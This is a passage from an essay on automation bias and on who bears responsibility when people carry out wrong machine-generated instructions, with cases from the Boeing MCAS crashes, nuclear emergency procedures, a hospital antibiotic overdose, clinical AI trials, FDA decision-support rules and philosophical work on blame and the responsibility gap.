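At the time of the Lion Air crash, the checklist described a runaway stabiliser as one that moved "continuously". MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts of up to about ten seconds. It stopped whenever a pilot used the electric trim switches, but could start again five seconds later. The crew also faced a vibrating control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not cut power to the stabiliser motor. A different crew, flying the same aircraft the day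 before, had cut the power and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. So the procedure could work, but its description of a runaway made it hard to recognise when it applied.

Burian, who studied emergency checklists at NASA, notes that their developers expect crews to use them under certain conditions. Boeing expected pilots to identify the problem within seconds, but the other alarms made this much less likely.

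After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the symptoms to pilots and instructed them to use the runaway procedure. The Ethiopian crew turned off the switches, but by then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down and the aircraft was flying very fast, and they could not turn the wheel by hand. Under the instructions, pilots could use the electric trim to reduce the forces before cutting the power, but they were not required to. A few minutes later, the crew apparently turned the power back on, although the instructions were to leave it off for the rest of the flight. MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed.

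Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS had played a part but complained that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. In the NTSB's view, a crew that properly followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft.

Dekker's double bind fits the decision to restore the power. Restoring it broke the instructions, but following them had left the pilots unable to turn the wheel. The double bind fits the criticism about engine power less well, because slowing down would have made the wheel easier to turn without conflicting with the stabiliser procedure. Still, the NTSB's argument depends on the pilots doing several things correctly within a few minutes, amid false warnings, using instructions that left the most helpful step optional. It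 shows that recovery was possible, but not that Boeing could reasonably rely on ordinary crews to manage it.

### Rules that allow people to depart

Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the general flight rules as far as needed, but must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. For scheduled airlines, 14 CFR 121.557 also lets pilots depart from prescribed operating procedures in an emergency.

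The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets the licensee, normally the company that operates the plant, take reasonable action that breaks a licence condition or technical specification. This is allowed only if the public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within the rules is "immediately apparent". At least one licensed senior operator must approve the action first, and the company must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour. An operator who skips an unsuitable step in an emergency procedure may not need this rule, because the step may not be part of the licence or the technical specifications.

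A pilot who uses the emergency authority takes a personal risk. The FAA may decide afterwards that there was no emergency, or that the pilot went further than necessary. Even if the FAA accepts the pilot's account, its decision doesn't settle a lawsuit over the result. At a nuclear plant, the company answers to the regulator for the departure, although the senior operator who approved it may also have to defend the decision. The words "immediately apparent" give both the company and the operator some protection from hindsight, since a safer option that engineers discover a week later would not have been apparent at the time.

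These rules address only one side of the double bind, because they let people depart from a procedure but don't protect someone who follows a bad one. They also place no responsibility on whoever wrote the procedure, so an organisation could issue a poor one and still expect the crew to recognise when an emergency requires them to ignore it.

### Procedures written by a language model

In cases like the leak scenario, a fixed set of procedures leads the crew past the page they need. A language model could help by writing steps for the actual combination of faults. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote operating steps from sensor readings in the 2025 reactor testbed experiment. More capable models can presumably handle more complicated faults, but they still depend on the readings they receive.

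The harder problem is reviewing steps that a model writes ten seconds before the crew needs them. Nobody can check them the way nuclear plants check their emergency procedures. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required plants to improve these procedures and to verify and validate them. Staff compare the steps with technical guidelines and try them out with operators, for example in a simulator. This process did not prevent the gaps that Roth and colleagues examined, but it gives people a chance to find mistakes before an emergency.

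Current research offers only partial substitutes. The *StepBench* judges used a reference procedure, which a crew facing a new combination of faults doesn't have. In the 2026 cause-and-effect system, a language model only explains approved actions. This makes the system easier to review, but it can't write a new procedure when those actions don't fit.

A plant could also run the generated steps through a computer simulation before showing them to the crew. This might reveal that a step would cut off the reactor's cooling. But if the simulation starts from the same false meter reading that led the language model to name the wrong valve, it may not reveal the error.

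Generated procedures could also make the double bind worse. The crews in the nuclear study could work out the intention behind a step that would undo their work, and a background document explained where judgement might be necessary. If a model writes an unfamiliar step, the operator can't easily tell whether it is a clever response to an unusual fault or a mistake. An operator who refuses the step could be rejecting the adaptation that the plant installed the model to provide.

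Generated procedures would be easier to check if they showed each new step beside the approved step it replaces, along with the reading that prompted the change. The crew would then have a few differences to review instead of a whole new procedure, and they would know which instrument to compare with another before operating a valve.

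## Advice a clinician may refuse

Clinicians have more freedom than pilots or reactor operators to reject a computer's output. A doctor can dismiss an alert, a pharmacist can send an order back, and a nurse can decline to give a dose that looks wrong. Several people should therefore have a chance to stop a bad instruction before it harms a patient, though sometimes none of them does.

### From a patient's record to an instruction

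Clinical decision support is software that applies rules or a statistical model to facts from a patient's record and gives a clinician information or advice to act on. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), contains dozens of examples. In one, the software warns a doctor who prescribes the heart drug digoxin that the patient's potassium is low, which can make digoxin more dangerous. Other programs rank possible diagnoses, list suitable asthma drugs, or recommend either seeing a surgeon or trying conservative treatment for chronic back pain. Programs for ordering children's medicines often multiply a dose per kilogram by the child's weight.

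A doctor usually sees the software's output while still deciding what to do, so the output serves as advice. A pharmacist then reviews the doctor's order and any alerts, and either approves the order or sends it back. The nurse receives a finished instruction specifying a drug, a dose and a time. She may refuse, but her role is to carry it out, and her screen may not show which parts a person chose and which a program calculated.

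### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one tablet of the antibiotic Septra that night, but a nurse gave him 38½. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed what happened in *The Overdose* (2015), a series of excerpts from his book *The Digital Doctor*.

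The error began with the units on the order screen. Doctors had to order by weight for children under 40 kg, and the boy weighed 38.6 kg. A junior doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 193 mg. The tablets contained 160 mg, and hospital policy did not let the pharmacist round the dose by that much himself, so he asked her to change the order to 160 mg. She reopened it and typed 160, but the unit was still milligrams per kilogram, so the program calculated a dose of 160 mg for each kilogram of the boy's weight, or 38½ tablets.

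The program did the multiplication correctly, but the unit was wrong, and the doctor could have seen this on her screen. She had little reason to think about the dose again, because she had already settled it with the pharmacist and was only typing in the agreed number.

It also warned her that the dose was too high, and she dismissed the alert. She saw many alerts that didn't matter, and according to Wachter, the one for a 39-fold overdose looked much like one for a dose slightly over the limit. The hospital had decided against blocking very large doses, partly because some of its patients took unusual doses in research studies.

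The order then went back to the pharmacist, who approved it after also dismissing an alert. He saw the number he had asked for, 160. He was supposed to check the doctor's order independently, but by then both of them were expecting the same number.

Next, a $7 million robot packed the 38½ tablets. The hospital's chief executive had welcomed the robot as a step towards eliminating human error, but it also replaced a person who would have had to count out the tablets by hand. The blog Rough Type, which quotes Wachter's description of the robot, comments that a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong.

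GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed like a lot to the nurse and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. When she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, the system confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. Some hours later he had a major seizure, which he survived.

### Why the scan looked like proof

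Suppose the nurse saw the tablets and thought there was an even chance the order was wrong. The scanner compares the package with the order, so it reports a match whenever the robot has filled the order correctly. The robot is as likely to do that when the doctor has ordered the wrong dose as when she has ordered the right one, so the match should not have changed the nurse's estimate.

Still, she understandably felt reassured. A scan rules out some common mistakes, such as giving one patient's tablets to another, and going ahead after a match is nearly always safe. She could also assume, correctly, that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the dose. Her guess about a research programme was reasonable too, because UCSF had kept very large doses possible for patients in such programmes.

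To test the order itself, the scanner would have had to compare the dose with something else, such as the usual maximum for the boy's weight. The two alerts had already made that comparison and detected the error, but the nurse apparently had no sign that they had appeared or that her colleagues had dismissed them.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't consult contrary evidence, from the strong kind, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The nurse's decision looks like strong automation bias, since she had the evidence in a cup in front of her. But that description leaves out her trust in the two colleagues who had approved the order. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, and the busy head nurse suggests that workload played some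 part.

Wachter told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the case was partly about a glitchy computer system but that there were larger problems. The sequence of events supports him. Better default units would have prevented this overdose, but staff handling the next wrong order, whatever its cause, would still have been tired of alerts and reassured by the scan.

### Dismissing alerts and following orders

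The doctor and the pharmacist acted as clinicians routinely do. Wachter reports that each month at UCSF, pharmacists received alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders, and doctors received about 17,000 alerts. People who see that many warnings, most of them unimportant, pay less attention to each one, which is called alert fatigue.

In a 2006 review of studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that clinicians had overridden about 53 per cent of some 157,000 outpatient alerts. The researchers judged roughly half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample was representative, clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all the outpatient alerts.

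People who ignore many correct warnings yet follow wrong instructions are perhaps doing whatever takes less effort. A doctor can dismiss an alert with a click and carry on with her plan, while a nurse who questions an order has to stop, find somebody and delay the medicine.

Experience also reinforces both habits. If one alert in 50 matters and one order in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a doctor who dismisses every alert is right 98 per cent of the time, and a nurse who carries out every order is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Both will rarely see a reason to change. The two habits combine to cause harm when a doctor dismisses an alert that matters and the nurse then carries out the order.

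Timing probably matters too. The West Point experiment suggested that people are reluctant to switch once they have made up their minds. A doctor has usually reached that point when an alert arrives, whereas a nurse receives the dose before forming a view. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had.

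Distrust of computers may account for some overrides. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that about 75 per cent of studies on the subject found that people distrusted or overrode algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. So a hospital that teaches staff to be more sceptical of computers could reduce overreliance on them but also lead staff to override more good advice.

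Cutting out trivial alerts looks more promising. In the example, removing nine-tenths of the 49 trivial alerts would raise the share that matter from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent, and doctors might start reading them. But it is hard to choose which alerts to remove, because one that looks trivial will occasionally matter.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Before language models became common in medicine, researchers had evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

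Training in the use of AI might protect people better than experience alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

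Three assessors who didn't know which advice each physician had received scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the errors.

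These averages understate the harm, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, their reasoning scores on the three flawed cases fell by about 28 points. Their first-choice diagnosis would still have been right in about 62 per cent of the flawed cases, so the wrong advice usually did not stop them from finding the answer.

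Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether physicians with partly flawed advice did better or worse than they would have alone.

### How much of the error comes from the advice

A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have reached it independently, since a case that misleads a program can mislead a person too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but the doctors could see the diagnoses it suggested in only some of them.

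When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 56 per cent of consultations if they could see it and 39 per cent if they couldn't. So about two-thirds of the agreement might have occurred without any advice. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 50 wrong suggestions in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

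Overall, the doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62 per cent without it. But the doctors working alone could not use reference materials, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. At least one author also worked for the company that makes the assistant.

Nurses carry out procedures written by others more often than doctors do, but few trials include them. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a study of 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each participant accepted or rejected an AI's recommendations on 21 short cases and learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct. In 11 of the cases,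 it was deliberately wrong.

Participants accepted 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones. At those rates, if 20 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, people would reject 10 of them along with about 160 correct ones. This estimate is a rough guide at best, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections and did not verify that participants were clinicians, and because diagnosis is not usually a nurse's job.

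Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The nurse at UCSF also had a doubt and went ahead. People who carry out machine-generated steps may therefore need an easy way to act on a doubt, such as a pharmacist who answers the phone quickly, at least as much as they need to be more suspicious.

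### When the results seem to confirm the machine

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover a program's mistakes by watching what happens to their patients, using fictitious patients and a fictitious drug. In the first experiment, an AI labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The 105 physicians in the analysis decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

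The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. Physicians with a more favourable view of AI were not significantly more influenced by the labels.

The physicians' decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 70 + 0.11 × 20), compared with 48 per cent of the others. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients well. To find the error, she would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but she would have left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

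In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise this. Jones and colleagues found that feedback made people much more careful with a consistently wrong assistant, but their participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. A patient's recovery or death is harder to interpret, because patients often get better after the wrong treatment and worse after the right one.

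### The FDA's independent-review test

US law relies on clinicians' ability to judge software for themselves. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. Developers can sell exempt software without the FDA first reviewing its safety and effectiveness. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
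2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test result.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it.

The FDA published its current interpretation on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, the information the software uses, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. Developers may satisfy the law in another way.

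In one FDA example, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass if it names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient fits them and reports missing information. In another, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails because the doctor can't tell which facts from the record the program used, which of them most influenced the suggestion, or whether the patients in its training data resembled hers.

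Software for urgent decisions also counts as a medical device, since a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one example. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". But in one of its examples, the FDA treats a prediction about the next 24 hours as too urgent, which gives developers some idea of what the term covers.

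In 2022 the FDA insisted that software offer more than one option. Now it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The FDA justifies its concern about urgent decisions by arguing that automation bias gets worse when people lack time. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency supports this with a single conference paper from 2004, which is thin support for a national policy. Newer trials do leave little doubt that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but they cast doubt on the assumption that clinicians with enough time will review advice well.

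### Whether clinicians can do the review

Spitzer and colleagues came closest to testing whether it helps clinicians to see the basis for a recommendation. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions, with no time limit. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in.

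| What the radiologists saw | Model's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses they followed | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first item) | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges in the third column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

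Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. The reasoning clearly did better at this than the ranked list. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no explanation. They may have outperformed that group mostly because they received better advice and followed correct advice more often. In cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning brought no significant benefit.

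The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format, so they could change a lot with other cases. Even so, they cast some doubt on the FDA's view that a prioritised list of options leaves room for a professional's judgement. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth diagnosis.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. In that case, a doctor who carefully checks the explanation is reviewing an argument for the recommendation rather than its basis.

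The overdose shows that clinicians may not review the basis for a dose even when it is very easy to do so. The doctor and the pharmacist could have checked it by reading a unit and doing one multiplication. The nurse was in a different position because the FDA's test concerns the professional who makes a diagnosis or treatment decision. Software could give the doctor a full explanation and still show the nurse only a number of tablets.

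There is still a good case for the test. A doctor who can see what information a program used may notice that the record is out of date, perhaps because the patient stopped taking a drug last week. No premarket FDA review could catch that. The test also keeps software for urgent decisions under FDA supervision, so the exemption covers tools whose errors people have more time to correct.

Stricter regulation would also have drawbacks. If every digoxin warning and drug-interaction check needed the FDA's permission, hospitals would get fewer of them and get them later. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes faster access to such products as one of the agency's aims. Patients would get worse care during the delay if the software improves care on average, as the assistant in the Spanish simulation seemed to.

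Defenders of the test can also point out that the trials did not reproduce the review it calls for. The radiologists saw GPT-4's reasoning, but not validation results or the guideline behind a recommendation. Doctors in practice can also order another test or ask a colleague, and they have to think about a patient's safety and a possible malpractice claim. This might make them more careful, although a busy clinic could easily make them less so.

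These arguments justify making developers disclose the basis for a recommendation, but not assuming that clinicians who can see that basis will catch the errors. Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so on average those who reviewed its advice would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of it. Review can still be worthwhile if the mistakes people catch are the most dangerous ones, but someone has to measure whether they are.

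The FDA already accepts that some developers may need to test whether users can review a recommendation's basis. It could ask them to include wrong recommendations in those tests and to count both the errors clinicians catch and the correct advice they reject. If one recommendation in 50 were wrong, a developer would need about 5,000 judgements to observe 100 responses to wrong advice. That would be a heavy burden for a small company with a simple reminder tool, but a reasonable one for the developer of a language model that suggests treatments in hundreds of hospitals.

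## How much responsibility the executor deserves

Executors have no way to detect some errors, and even careful ones can overlook others, so a low catch rate doesn't show how much blame a particular executor deserves. Philosophers usually start by asking whether she could have acted otherwise (the control condition) and whether she knew, or should have known, what was at stake (the knowledge condition).

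### Three technicians and one wrong message

Imagine that technicians at three plants each receive a wrong message to close valve 12. Each closes it, and steam burns a colleague. A language model wrote Ana's message, which she can't interpret, and she couldn't learn more from anything near the valve. Ben has a thermometer, ten minutes and the right to refuse, but he doesn't check the thermometer. Carla has the same three things and does check it. The reading seems a little high to her, but she closes the valve because the program is usually right.

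Like the technician in the original case, Ana arguably meets the control condition. Whether she meets the knowledge condition depends on how much a person has to foresee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief about the specific kind of harm that occurred, while John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini accept a belief that somebody might get hurt. Ana knew she didn't understand the step, and she could have guessed that closing the wrong valve in a chemical plant might hurt someone. But ignoring a real leak might hurt someone too. If she had no way to compare the two risks, she had no good reason to refuse, and she deserves little or no blame.

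Ben didn't know that the reactor was hot, but he should have. He had learned in training that valve 12 supplies the cooling water, but it didn't cross his mind. Some philosophers would excuse him, because they think a person is blameworthy only if they have the relevant belief consciously in mind when acting. Others reply with cases like that of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food, yet still seems blameworthy. They also object that people could otherwise escape blame by not thinking about what they were doing. This objection is especially strong here, because automation bias is partly a habit of not thinking, and accepting that habit as an excuse would most excuse the people who relied most on the machine.

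Carla's doubt may not have been a good reason to refuse, although she may look like the worst of the three because she was free to refuse and had some awareness of the danger. Suppose 2 per cent of messages are wrong, and a slightly high reading is five times as common with a wrong message as with a correct one. Her message then has about a 9 per cent chance of being wrong. Closing the valve is still probably right, and may be the safer choice if a leak would do serious harm. Her failure to phone the control room is harder to defend, if a call would have taken only one of her ten minutes.

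Blaming Carla more than Ben would be strange, since she did the checking that he neglected. An inquiry might still blame her more, because she knew more than he did. Her colleagues would then learn that it is safer not to check, or at least not to mention what they find.

All three were also unlucky, because the same actions would have hurt nobody if the reactors had been shut down that day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman denies that the consequences of an action make a person any more to blame for deciding to do it. If that is right, a plant's managers should object to Ben's failure to look just as much on days when it does no harm.

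### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Even if Ana doesn't meet the knowledge condition at the valve, she may still be to blame because of an earlier choice, such as skipping a training session that would have taught her to interpret the message. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this kind of responsibility "derivative" and the search for the earlier choice "tracing."

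The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a choice a "benighting act", because it leaves the person ignorant later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that tracing works only if the person controlled the earlier act, the act caused the ignorance, it was wrong, and the person deserves blame for it. Each of these conditions can fail. Ana's employer may have held the session while she was on shift. Or the session may have covered only procedures that engineers had written, in which case attending would not have helped her with one that a language model wrote on the day.

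Tracing can also fail because the person lacked foresight. In "The Trouble with Tracing", Vargas argues that in many cases where tracing looks plausible, the person doesn't meet the knowledge condition. Suppose Ana took the job when her tablet showed only procedures that she could study in advance, and the plant switched to the language model two years later. She chose the job freely, but she could hardly have foreseen that it would involve following steps she didn't understand.

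The tracing may also never end. If Ana skipped the session because she didn't realise it mattered, she is to blame for skipping it only if she is also at fault for that ignorance, perhaps because she ignored an email about it. If she didn't realise the email mattered, we have to look for a still earlier fault. Zimmerman and others argue that the tracing can stop only at a choice the person knew to be wrong. People seldom make such choices, so this argument would excuse a great many people, including careless managers and engineers.

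Timpe (2018) replies in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that tracing is much less troublesome once philosophers examine the knowledge condition more closely. For example, Timpe allows that beliefs a person holds but isn't thinking about at the time can meet the condition. Most technicians know in this sense that safety training prevents injuries, so one who skips it for no good reason can deserve some blame for what follows. It is much less plausible that accepting a job makes a person responsible for whatever the employer's software later instructs.

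Tracing also leads to people other than the executor. Whoever required technicians to act within two minutes had weeks to consider the limit, could have made it longer, and could easily have foreseen that people in a hurry would not check. That decision meets both conditions far better than anything Ana did.

### Soldiers and employees

In their defense, executors sometimes compare themselves to soldiers under orders. People generally don't blame a soldier for destroying a building that a commander had credibly but wrongly reported to be empty. They do blame a soldier who shoots prisoners on command, and international criminal law likewise rejects the defense of superior orders when an order is manifestly unlawful.

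This standard would excuse nearly every executor. An order to shoot prisoners is plainly wrong to anyone who hears it, but "close valve 12" reads the same whether the pipe is leaking or a meter has drifted. An order for 38½ antibiotic tablets is closer to manifestly wrong, but even then the nurse could think of an innocent explanation. However, a technician who refuses an instruction usually risks a reprimand or her job, while a soldier may risk prison, so the technician has less of an excuse if she sees the danger and obeys.

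An employee following a manager's orders is a closer comparison. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes the sociologist Max Weber's ideal official, who carries out orders "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". In exchange for giving up the freedom to act on their own views, officials carry little or no blame for what they do in their role, as long as they follow the rules and remain accountable to legitimate superiors.

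The exchange is fair only if somebody higher up accepts the blame that the official avoids. A manager who tells a technician to close a valve can explain the decision and be disciplined for it, but a program cannot. If a program replaces the manager and nobody accepts the blame for its instructions, the technician gives up her discretion and keeps the blame, which leaves her much worse off than Weber's official.

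Even a good agreement about who is responsible would leave the executor with some responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson point out that public bodies depend on officials who interpret vague instructions, question bad ones and sometimes blow the whistle. A technician who can see steam escaping beside a colleague can't excuse herself by saying that closing the valve was the program's decision.

### The responsibility gap

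Perhaps nobody deserves the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this will happen increasingly often as machines learn from experience. An ordinary machine's manual describes what it will do, which gives the operator control over it. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer if it doesn't.

Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns which terrain is easy to cross by storing pictures of ground it has already covered. It then steers itself into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the decision was based on what the vehicle had recorded since landing. Matthias writes that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

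A responsibility gap can remain even when a person carries out every step. Ana turned the valve's wheel, but she contributed only that movement and didn't understand the reason for it. Matthias discusses a similar case, a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects the suggestion that an expert should verify each diagnosis, because the program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. The same problem arises when a company uses a language model to guide untrained workers through repairs.

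But Matthias probably overstates the gap. A developer may be unable to predict which procedures will be wrong but still know from testing that about one in 50 will be. A developer who releases the system at that error rate chooses to do so and can foresee the results in general terms. Matthias concedes something like this in a footnote about a learning elevator, whose manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without an adequate warning. If general foresight is enough for blame, the gap includes only errors that nobody had reason to expect after proper testing. Those errors are more like the loss of a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, an accident whose cost Matthias thinks society should share.

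### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a test of whether people have meaningful control over an automated system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains its two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would be different if their reasons were different. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

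The plant's program fails the tracking condition. The managers want to stop leaks, and the program responds to signs of a leak. They also want to keep a running reactor cool, but the program sends the same message whether or not the reactor is running. Baum and colleagues describe a similar distinction between reasons close to an action, such as slowing for a pedestrian, and more distant ones, such as getting home safely. A system can respond well to the first kind without responding to the second.

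An executor can sometimes respond to a danger when the program does not. If Ben had read the thermometer and refused, the plant as a whole would have responded to the danger of overheating. Ana couldn't have done this. Having a person carry out the procedure improves control only if that person can notice a reason to stop and act on it.

The tracing condition is easier to satisfy. In the original valve case, the software company's manager knew that the program never checked the reactor and could be held responsible for selling the program. The condition requires only one such person, so a company could appoint a single well-informed manager and leave hundreds of executors not knowing how the system works. That might still be fair to the executors, provided the manager actually takes the blame. But having somebody to blame does not make the valve safer if the program still fails the tracking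 condition.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

Schmitz and Bryson reject the idea that AI inevitably creates responsibility gaps. They argue that when responsibility disappears inside an organisation, it is because people negligently designed the organisation or its technology in a way that allowed this. They recommend clear lines of human accountability and say that people who work with AI must be able to verify that it works correctly. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, similarly argues that responsibility "must be governed, not assumed". Longo warns that blame otherwise tends to fall on the operator nearest the system.

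Baum and colleagues propose that whoever sets an AI agent's goals and limits should be answerable for the results, even if they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Before giving technicians any generated procedures, a plant could apply this idea by naming the manager who will answer for those procedures.

Matthias could object that naming a manager doesn't give the manager any more control, and he considers it unjust to blame someone for an error that nobody could have predicted. That is a good objection to assigning blame in advance, but a weak one to assigning the duty to explain what happened, help the injured person and fix the system, because a manager can do all of that without being at fault. There may still be some harm for which nobody deserves blame, and an organisation doesn't need to blame anyone for it.

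The greater danger is that the organisation will assign responsibility to the executor. A plant could make accountability clear by having technicians tap "I have verified this step" before every valve. But Longo notes that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt or disagree. Holding them responsible is fair only if they have actual power, such as the power to change the time limit or install a thermometer.

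Developers and deployers could also try to assign responsibility to the machine. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest giving some AI agents obligations of their own, enforced by seizing their funds or software. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. This might help if an agent's owner is dead or untraceable. But the companies behind the plant's program are easy to find, and holding the program responsible would mostly help them avoid responsibility.

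### Measuring the executor's share of the decision

Two groups of researchers have tried to quantify responsibility. Both start from causal responsibility, so a person with a high score does not necessarily deserve blame.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of an action remains uncertain once the machine's output is known. Let Y be the machine's output and Z the action that follows. In the simplest case, the human share of responsibility is

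H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the instruction, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after they see it.
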